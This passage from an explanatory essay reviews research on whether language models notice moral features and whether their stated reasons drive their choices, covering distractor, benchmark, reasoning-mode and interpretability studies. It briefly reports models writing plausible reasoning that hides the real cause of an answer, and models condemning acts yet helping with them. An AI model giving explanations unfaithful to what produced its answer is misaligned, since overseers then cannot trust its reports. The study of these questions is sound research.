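For these vignettes, 586 people compared the answers, which now included some by professional philosophers.

The researchers turned the comparisons into scores on a log-odds scale, with the public's answers set at 0. A model with score β should beat the public's answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β), so a model scoring −0.35 should win about 41% of the time. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features and the share of wins each implies. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the public.

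| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did worse than the public on any of the five questions. On the new vignettes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse at weighting the features. No model differed from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at naming missing information. The models therefore seem to have trouble finding what matters rather than reasoning about it. This is not quite certain, because the assessors judged each model's reasons in light of the features it had listed, so a model could still do well by giving a good reason for caring about a minor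 feature.

The differences are modest, and the human answers had an advantage. Several people answered each vignette, and the researchers used the most substantial answer so that the assessors would have moral features to compare. For each model, they used the first of five attempts.

That advantage existed in both experiments, so it can't by itself explain why the models did well in one and badly in the other. But each experiment used a different dozen human answers to set the scale's zero point. If the people who answered the new vignettes happened to write better answers, every model would seem to have got worse. Models may also have seen the published vignettes in training. One is the story of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and psychologists have discussed it for decades. Clutter is therefore only one possible cause of the reversal. A cleaner experiment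 would use two versions of each new case, as with Nadia's, and give both to the same models and people.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have affected the ratings and that their 12 cases, mostly about families and friends, cover only a small part of morality.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any question, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps training in moral philosophy adds little when the problem is whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend has cheated. Or the assessors, who were members of the public, may not have recognised what was better about a philosopher's list. Marcus raised that objection to online raters of moral advice, and it also applies to the models' scores here.

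### Irrelevant stories before a case

Irrelevant details can also affect a verdict directly. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell something pleasant and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question the experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They used 30 short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. In one pleasant story, you read the newspaper over a quiet Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty.

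They put each story in front of a moral case, joined by the word "Later". In 687 of the cases one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to choose the action that follows a moral rule over the one that breaks it:

| Model | No story (%) | Pleasant story (%) | Neutral story (%) | Unpleasant story (%) |
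|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20 | 74.69 | 75.71 | 66.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98 | 99.05 | 98.79 | 86.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55 | 98.07 | 97.91 | 95.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82 | 99.71 | 99.64 | 98.75 |

Shaw and colleagues report that irrelevant stories can shift moral judgements by over 30%. That figure comes from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. A neutral story about a hairdo lowered its performance by about 20 points, so most of the drop was not due to emotion. Qwen3-4B is a better example of an emotional effect, because only the unpleasant stories made its choices worse.

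GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four, lost about one point. Its probability of choosing the wrong action still rose from 0.18% to 1.25%, which would matter in a product that handles millions of requests.

The stories affected judgements of other people too. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from 11.9% to 33.1%. The researchers also used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Without a story, Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming only the poster was 48.5%. This fell to 12.4% after an unpleasant story and 22.1% after a neutral one, so again much of the drop came from having any story at all.

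This may not all be moral failure, because the researchers asked the models which action they "would" take, not which they should take. When they let Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning, one response mentioned that a messy roommate in the story might have put the user in a bad mood. That is sensible to consider when predicting what the user will do, but irrelevant to what they ought to do. Asking "What should you do?" would show how much of the effect depends on this ambiguity.

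Reasoning reduced the effect in the clear cases but didn't remove it. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect for the Gemma and Llama models.

### Moral content that models miss

Models can miss moral content even when a text has no irrelevant detail. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared how several models and human annotators labelled tweets and Reddit comments using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For instance, a post about the sadness of seeing children separated from their families falls under care.

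Claude Sonnet 4 missed 31.6% of the Reddit comments that annotators had labelled as being about care, 53.5% of those about loyalty and 69.5% of those about sanctity. GPT-4o-mini missed 90.3% of the sanctity comments. An older, smaller kind of model that the researchers had trained for this task missed far fewer. The models did better when they only had to detect whether a comment had any moral content, and Sonnet 4 then missed 17.8% of the comments that did.

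The researchers found that models needed explicit instructions to look for more moral content, and infer that language models inherently under-detect it. With the fuller instructions, Sonnet 4 missed only 6.7% of the comments with moral content, but it also found moral content in 62.6% of the comments that had none, up from 36.9%. The instructions seem to have made it report moral content more readily without improving its ability to recognise it.

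A comment was also labelled moral if even one annotator thought it was, so a model that always agreed with the majority would appear to miss many moral comments. Skórski and Landowska speak of "fundamental limitations", but their results could equally mean that the models need clearer signs of a moral issue than the most sensitive annotator does. How clear the signs should be depends on the job, since a moderator looking for threats may accept many false alarms, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will not.

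### A more optimistic result

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by Kilov and several of the same colleagues, reaches a more favourable conclusion about newer models. The researchers built their benchmark, MORPH-1K, from 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote. In one, Anika's family meets every New Year to divide the care of its older members, and she wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency instead.

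The researchers then added three kinds of noise. They put one of Shaw and colleagues' stories before the case, put an unrelated conversation between a chatbot and a real user before it, or inserted irrelevant details into it. In the version with added details, Anika works as a nurse, a clock ticks, and somebody taps a glass with a spoon. Eight models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to list the morally relevant features of each version. The noise should not matter morally, so a model should list the same features with or without it, as in the pairs about Friday and Monday.

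Two lists can make the same points in different words, so the researchers needed a way to compare meanings. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long row of numbers (4,096 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. You can think of each row as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature in list A, the researchers found its closest match in list B, and then they averaged the results:

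S(A, B) = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the features in list A, and each bⱼ is a feature in list B. They also compared the lists in the other direction, starting from list B.

Even unrelated moral cases share some vocabulary, so a model's lists for them will not score 0. To set a threshold, the researchers compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The average score ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. If a model's clean and noisy lists scored no higher than its threshold, there would be no evidence that it was tracking the same moral content in both.

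All eight models easily cleared their thresholds, with averages between 0.80 and 0.86. The number of features they listed was less stable. It changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, with pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories counted separately. The researchers think the noise altered how the models divided and worded their points but left the moral content much the same.

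### Whether similar text means the same morality

The measure can detect a collapse. When the researchers tried it on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model from 2024, several scores fell to around or below the threshold. A small but important change is harder to detect.

Suppose a model lists eight features of the clean row 14 case. Its noisy list repeats seven of them, each with a similarity of 0.88, but omits the customer's £400. The closest thing left might be the manager's reliance on the accounts, with a similarity of 0.60. The score is then

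(7 × 0.88 + 0.60) ÷ 8 = 0.845

which is well inside the range that the researchers found. In the other direction the score is 0.88, because everything in the noisy list has a good match. The model has lost the main reason not to change the row, and both scores look healthy.

A single word can also reverse the moral meaning of a sentence. "The patient agreed to the operation" and "The patient never agreed to the operation" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together.

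The benchmark also has a floor for its scores but no ceiling, which would be the typical score for two lists made from the same clean case. Even those lists would not score 1, because models' answers vary from run to run. The noise would have made almost no difference if such pairs typically scored 0.86, but quite a lot if they scored 0.95. The researchers collected three answers to each version and merged them, but they could have found the missing figure by comparing the three clean answers with one another.

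They acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. The benchmark also has no cases in which a relevant fact changes. For example, if Anika's relatives all volunteered to share the work equally, the point about women doing unpaid care should disappear from the list.

The MORPH-1K cases were also easier than the ones about Ethan and the cat. GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details without changing the existing wording, so the original moral language and explicit dilemmas remained. The researchers had also used a dictionary of moral words to select cases that contained many of them. Anika's case ends with the question of whether respect for family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles, so a model hardly needs to work out what matters.

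The two results are therefore compatible. The models of 2026 may be better at noticing, the cases may have been easier, or the measure may have missed what human assessors would have caught. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by giving the newer models the 12 vignettes from 2025 and having people compare the answers as before. The findings from the stories about breakfast and drunks don't conflict with these results either, because Shaw and colleagues measured choices. A model could list the same considerations after an unpleasant story and still choose differently.

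### When nobody asks about morality

If somebody asks you to list the fire hazards in a room, you will probably spot the heater under the curtains, but you might not notice it if they ask you to hang a picture.

Nearly all of these experiments measure prompted noticing. Kilov and colleagues told each model that it would answer questions about "moral aspects" of a story. The MORPH-1K prompt instructed models to provide all the morally relevant features. The models that wrote checklists for Zhu and Lazar and those that labelled tweets also had tasks that were explicitly about moral content. Shaw and colleagues gave their models no such hint, but had them choose between two actions, one of which was often plainly wrong. Piantadosi asked for a Python program, so his examples depended on unprompted noticing, where the model has to recognise for itself that there is a moral question.

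In the cat rescue story, Ethan noticed the children without being asked about them, whereas the models given the story had instructions to look for something moral.

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu argue that an AI system should recognise a moral issue even when the user has not asked about one. In their April 2025 experiment, instead of testing for this, they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how difficult three kinds of choice were. In a "taboo" trade-off, a moral value competes with an ordinary one, such as workers' safety with profit. In a "tragic" trade-off, both options protect a moral value, as when a company can afford to make its factory safer or cleaner but not both. A "routine" trade-off involves no moral value, such as choosing between a better salary and a shorter commute.

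The models always chose the moral value in the taboo trade-offs and rated them easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.30. Tragic trade-offs averaged 4.69 and routine ones 4.93, but the difference was not significant. People in earlier research found tragic choices harder than routine ones. Claude differed most from them, rating routine choices at 5.61 and tragic ones at 4.60. The models could evidently identify trade-offs in which only one option had a moral value behind it. But they were asked for a decision after reading scenarios that openly mentioned safety and pollution, so a model that never noticed a moral issue unprompted could do just as well.

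The coding tasks that Rabbi and colleagues used come closer to testing whether models notice what matters without being prompted. The basic prompts did not mention fairness, and many of the resulting programs were biased. But even these tasks included gender or religion among the inputs, whereas Helen's email doesn't mention a customer.

A fuller test could start with 100 ordinary office jobs, each containing a moral problem that the request does not mention. Each job would also need a harmless version. In the harmless version of row 14, the customer has paid £800 for the 40 lamps, and Helen wants Nadia to correct a typing error in the total. The researchers would ask the model only to do the work, then count how often it raised the problem in the original jobs and how often it raised one in the harmless versions. The second count matters because a model that questioned every spreadsheet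 would find all 100 problems but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

They could then show the model the same 100 jobs in new conversations and ask it to identify the morally relevant features. Suppose it found the problem in 90 of them when asked, but had raised it in only 30 while doing the work. The existing tests would measure something close to the 90, but Helen's request depends on how often the model raises the problem without being asked.

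A model can raise a problem without refusing to help. The best reply to Helen may be a question, such as "The customer seems to have paid £400 too much. Have you refunded it?" Several models were good at naming missing information when Kilov and colleagues asked them to, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at it than the public even on the cluttered vignettes. These results don't show whether a model would ask Helen this without being prompted.

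If the model only changes the row, it may have missed the overcharge, or it may have noticed it and decided it was not its concern. Asking the model afterwards won't show which happened, because the question would draw its attention to the overcharge. The researchers would have to examine what the model wrote or computed before it made the change.

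## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict and the action

If a chatbot refuses to change row 14 and explains that the firm owes the customer £400, the debt may have caused the refusal. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write such explanations after refusals of this kind, whatever caused this one. The model has moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense only if the debt helped produce the refusal.

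Researchers have used three methods to look for evidence on whether a model's stated reasons produce its verdict and action. They compare the reasons a model gives before its answer with those it gives afterwards. They check whether its choices fit its stated reasons. If a developer has published the model's weights, they can also examine the numbers it computes while it works on a case, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

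### Reasons given before and after the decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 vignettes about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model had to choose which of two groups to save, each with one to five people and differing in age, gender, social status or fitness. The model reasoned step by step before deciding in one condition, and decided before giving its reasons in the other.

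Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning they appeal to duties, rights or fairness. Subtracting the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist reasons gives a score between −1 (all deontological) and +1 (all consequentialist).

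| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Balance of reasons, dilemmas about age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Balance of reasons, dilemmas about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| How often the model saved the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues report that chains of thought favour duty and later explanations favour outcomes. The averages only partly fit this summary. When the reasoning came first, the score was 0.052, which means that about 53% of the reasons concerned outcomes and 47% concerned duty. When the decision came first, the share of outcome reasons rose to about 62%.

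Models saved the larger group about 79% of the time when they reasoned before deciding and 64% when they decided first. The prompts differed mainly in this order, so writing out the reasoning first must have changed some of the choices.

Models that reasoned first saved more people but appealed to outcomes less, so it is hard to tell which reasons led to their choices. This apparent contradiction comes partly from how the study classifies reasons. It counts "Every life has equal value" as a duty reason, but anyone who believes it will probably save five people instead of one. Samway and colleagues found that models that often gave this kind of reason tended to save the larger group. They suspect that a model forced to decide first relies on associations it learned in training, such as those with a person's age or status, and then constructs an outcome-based justification.

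That may be right, but the models often made different decisions in the two conditions, which would call for different reasons. A cleaner comparison would use only the vignettes in which a model made the same choice in both conditions.

Reasons that a model gives before its answer can also misrepresent what produced the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then tended to choose "(A)" for the next question too, and wrote plausible reasoning for it that never mentioned the pattern.

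Some developers let users switch a model's reasoning on or off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026), an independent researcher, gave five newer models 100 moral scenarios in both modes, three times each. The models had to give a verdict, name the ethical theory behind it and add two or three sentences of reasons.

| Model | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Verdicts that changed (%) | Named theories that changed (%) |
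|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 |

Reasoning changed the named theory more often than it changed the verdict. An easy case often has several sufficient reasons, so this doesn't establish that the models reached a verdict first and then picked a theory to fit it. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both leave row 14 alone, for example, and someone could switch from one argument to the other without having made either up. All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios before any reasoning. Some of the changes are also due to chance, since repeating a prompt in the same mode altered the verdict in up to 7 scenarios and the named theory in up to 22.

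Reasoning seems to have had a larger effect on the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, although Madur warns that the result is not statistically secure. Claude's reasoning was only 33 tokens long, about two sentences, which is too short to test the effect of longer deliberation.

### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

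The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave people dilemmas such as Heinz's and sorted their reasons into six stages of moral development. People's reasons begin with punishment and self-interest, move on to what others expect and what the rules say, and in a few cases reach abstract principles. The table applies his stages to row 14, with invented reasons on both sides:

| Stage | What the person appeals to | A reason to leave row 14 alone | A reason to change it |
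|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | The software would catch me | She would make my life miserable if I refused |
| 2 | Self-interest | There is nothing in it for me | She would cover for me again |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | My manager thinks I am honest | A good friend would help |
| 4 | Rules and order | Company policy forbids it | Policy says that the price must match the payment |
| 5 | Rights and fair agreements | The customer agreed to a lower price | The firm broke its agreement with her about warnings |
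| 6 | Universal principles | Nobody may use a customer merely as a source of money | A person's livelihood matters more than a line in the accounts |

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* applied these stages to more than 600 responses that 13 models gave to six well-known dilemmas. Other language models rated 86% of the responses at Stage 5 or 6 and 10% at Stage 4. The paper puts about half of human adults at Stage 4 and only a fifth at Stages 5 and 6. Even Ministral 8B, a small model, had an average stage of 5.17.

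For most models, the stage of the reasons was associated with the stage of the choice. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. This gap between reasons and choices was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason. The researchers call the gap "moral decoupling" and suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which a model learns from training to use the language of mature moral reasoning without learning to reason that way.

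Kohlberg's stages are hard to apply here because he assigned them to reasons, not choices. As the two right-hand columns show, a person at any stage could leave the row alone or change it. To assign a stage to a choice alone, researchers must judge which reasons would normally lead to it, and the finding of decoupling can be no more reliable than that judgement. The psychologist Carol Gilligan also objected in 1982 that the scale ranks abstract justice above care for particular people, so it may wrongly rate a choice made out of concern for a friend as immature.

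The high scores prove little because, as the researchers acknowledge, developers reward answers that mention rights and dignity, and the top stages consist largely of such answers. As a partial check, the researchers point to a model trained mainly for programming, which should have been rewarded less for this, and say that it scored lower. But its average in their table is 5.33, higher than that of six other models, including GPT-4o.

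They also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and inferred that the models were not reasoning about the particular problem. But a committed Kantian would also score at stage 6 on every dilemma, while giving quite different reasons in the Heinz dilemma and in a case about a broken promise. To support the inference, they would need evidence that the models' reasons did not fit the cases.

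### Condemning an act and helping with it

A more direct comparison is to ask a model whether something is wrong and then ask it to help. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* did this with its harmless taboo acts. The models judged the acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. Their verdicts depended more on how bothersome they rated an act than on how harmful they rated it, as people's usually do.

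When the researchers let GPT-5 act on requests, it consistently condemned the acts but often helped users carry them out. It always refused in a comparison case where the user had an openly malicious purpose.

The researchers see this as a failure to turn moral evaluation into action. More charitably, GPT-5 may have treated harmless acts as the user's own business, just as a librarian may fetch a novel she thinks depraved because she believes that adults may choose their own books. If so, its verdict of "wrong" did not decide whether it would help, and malice or expected harm probably did. Asking such a model whether fraud is wrong would then do little to predict what it will do with the accounts.

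*Crocodile Tears*, from the Ash Center at Harvard Kennedy School, describes a similar gap. The four models it studied reported feeling conflicted about hard trade-offs and then made sweeping, decisive choices. That isn't necessarily a contradiction either, since a doctor with one ventilator and two patients may be torn and still follow the same policy every time. It would be one if the reported conflict meant that the model rated the options as nearly equal, because we would then expect its choices to vary.

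### Whether the choices express anything

Libert and colleagues ask whether a model's choices are coherent enough to express any value at all, without considering its stated reasons. They gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before a legal review. In another, it decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a user of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the model can answer directly or send a link.

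Each job came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. The upgrade, for example, cost anything from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Coherent choices had to meet four conditions:

- Rewording the case does not change the choice.
- As the stakes rise, the choices move in one direction or stay the same, but do not go back and forth.
- The model makes the same choice when it meets the same case again.
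- If everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge permit it, the model takes it.

Each condition has a score, S, M, D and P in the order of the list, with a maximum of 1. The overall score is

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

with P counted as 0 if it is negative. A model that fails one condition completely therefore scores 0, however well it does on the rest. The best average over the three jobs was 0.75, for Kimi K2.6, and the worst was 0.53, for GPT-5.4.

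Rewording had the most striking effect. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action 99 percentage points more often with one wording than with another. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case.

The experiment didn't measure stated reasons, but its result bears on them. Suppose a model answers the question about data and explains that customers deserve a straight answer. That reason applies to all five wordings, so if the model sends a link when someone rewords the case, the reason cannot be the whole cause of its choice. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) suggests one possible mechanism, the "vocabulary trap", in which incidental words activate internal features associated with some subject, and these features change the verdict although the moral content is the same. This is still a hypothesis, based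 on an exploratory study of one model.

In the same experiment, 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored at least 0.9 on how consistently recommendations moved in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest, as one would hope. A model can respond to price in this way and still be sensitive to wording, because wording may change its recommendation at a middling price, where the considerations are close.

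Consistency can also come from following a rule too rigidly. In the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet gave openness so much weight that it kept giving out details after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its words and actions agreed, but neither took account of the new facts. It still scored 0.81 for that job, although it chose the option everyone wanted in only about 72% of the relevant runs.

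Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three jobs, each with a single yes-or-no decision, and they advise caution about the scores. They also did not test people, who might score well below 1.

### What a model represents and what it uses

A language model computes its answer from internal numbers called activations, or hidden states. Researchers may be able to read a moral concept from these numbers even if the model doesn't use it to answer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that moral concepts can be read from the activations of OLMo-2 7B, but describes its tests of whether the model uses them as preliminary, because the researchers had not checked whether unrelated changes to the activations would do as much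 damage.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied how 14 models represent the five concerns of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty. For care, they averaged the hidden states that a model produced for about 200 scenarios about care, and subtracted the average for scenarios about other things:

v = average(care scenarios) − average(other scenarios)

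The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. If the model represents care, a new text about care should lie further along v than other texts do. Yu and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts that people had already labelled. The prediction held for all five concerns in all seven models that had only been through pre-training, so models learn these distinctions by predicting text, before anyone trains them to behave well. Some of the differences were small. The researchers claim only that every result exceeded 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

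Much as Sauter and Schirmer did, they then added a multiple of v to the hidden state, in this case while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

new state = old state + α × v

As α increased, the model's answers gave more weight to the concern in question, and a negative α made them give it less weight. The answers changed almost in proportion to α in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

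This is evidence that the direction can influence a model's reported values, but weaker evidence that the model uses the direction without intervention. If you whisper "think of the customer" to Ben and he leaves row 14 alone, this shows that the thought can influence him, but not that he would have had it unprompted. Rating statements on a questionnaire is also quite different from judging a case.

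A better test is to remove a piece of information. If the model's answer changes, it was using that information. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran this test on 14 small and medium-sized models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had the model complete sentences like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". For comparison, they wrote pairs about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked 242 pairs, and 227 passed.

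Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers copied each head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how far the answer moved. In each model, they picked the ten heads that seemed most important for moral answers. Removing these heads weakened the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 everyday cases from the ETHICS dataset, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads, which shows that the models use the selected heads.

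But the heads mattered just as much when the model judged a rude remark or a risky shortcut, so they were not specific to moral judgement. Mostly the same components even responded to phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to somebody.

Given a few examples, the models could nevertheless name the right standard for 81% to 92% of the phrases. Liga and colleagues then removed the direction encoding this distinction from eight of the models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2% to 11%. A model may therefore classify theft as a moral matter and rudeness as a matter of manners but make little use of the difference when it condemns them.

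Kant would have objected, since he thought that duty and prudence make different demands on us. The result less clearly counts against moral judgement in general. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for morality or one capacity for evaluating all conduct, and nobody takes the second view to mean that people make no moral judgements. The experiment also covers only short phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters, which completed a sentence without deliberating. A larger model that reasons at length about row 14 might use the distinction more.

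### People justify their verdicts afterwards too

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then use reasoning to defend them. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and enjoy it. Many people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention birth defects, and the interviewer reminds them of the contraception. After a few more of their reasons are rebutted this way, some say they can't explain why it is wrong but they know it is. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many people don't believe the affair was harmless, so the reasons they gave may have been their real ones.

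In another experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word. Some then condemned a blameless student representative because the word appeared in a story about him, and a few invented suspicions to explain why. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering language models' internal states towards disgust similarly made them condemn acts more severely. It also notes that psychologists still dispute how reliable such effects are in people.

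In 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the statements in a survey of moral opinions after people had answered them. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before.

If a moral judgement required an accurate account of what produced it, people would make far fewer moral judgements than we suppose. The hypnotised student had no good reason to condemn the representative, so perhaps that verdict was not a judgement based on reasons. But the same student can judge other cases properly, and a model's invented justification in one case is likewise little evidence of how it will judge the next.

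People can also work out accurate reasons for a verdict after they have reached it. An experienced bookkeeper might feel that something is wrong with row 14 before she can say what, then do the multiplication and find the missing £400. Years of checking invoices have taught her to react to this kind of discrepancy, and she would have felt nothing if the customer had paid the right price. The process behind her verdict has to respond to the relevant fact, but it need not do so in words. By that standard, a model is not disqualified because its written reasoning had no effect on its choice. It is a more serious problem if the choice reverses when someone rephrases the case, because the process has then responded to the wording instead of the relevant fact.

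Even if people and models both invent their reasons, the reasons people give can have more lasting effects. Haidt thought that reasons matter mainly between people, who change one another's intuitions by arguing. Once Amira has told her manager that the firm owes the customer £400, she will find it awkward to hide the next overcharge and may come to care more about such debts, even if she thought of the reason only when he asked. A chatbot's explanation can influence its later answers in the same conversation, because it becomes part of the text the model works from, but it doesn't affect the next conversation unless the developer stores it or trains on it.
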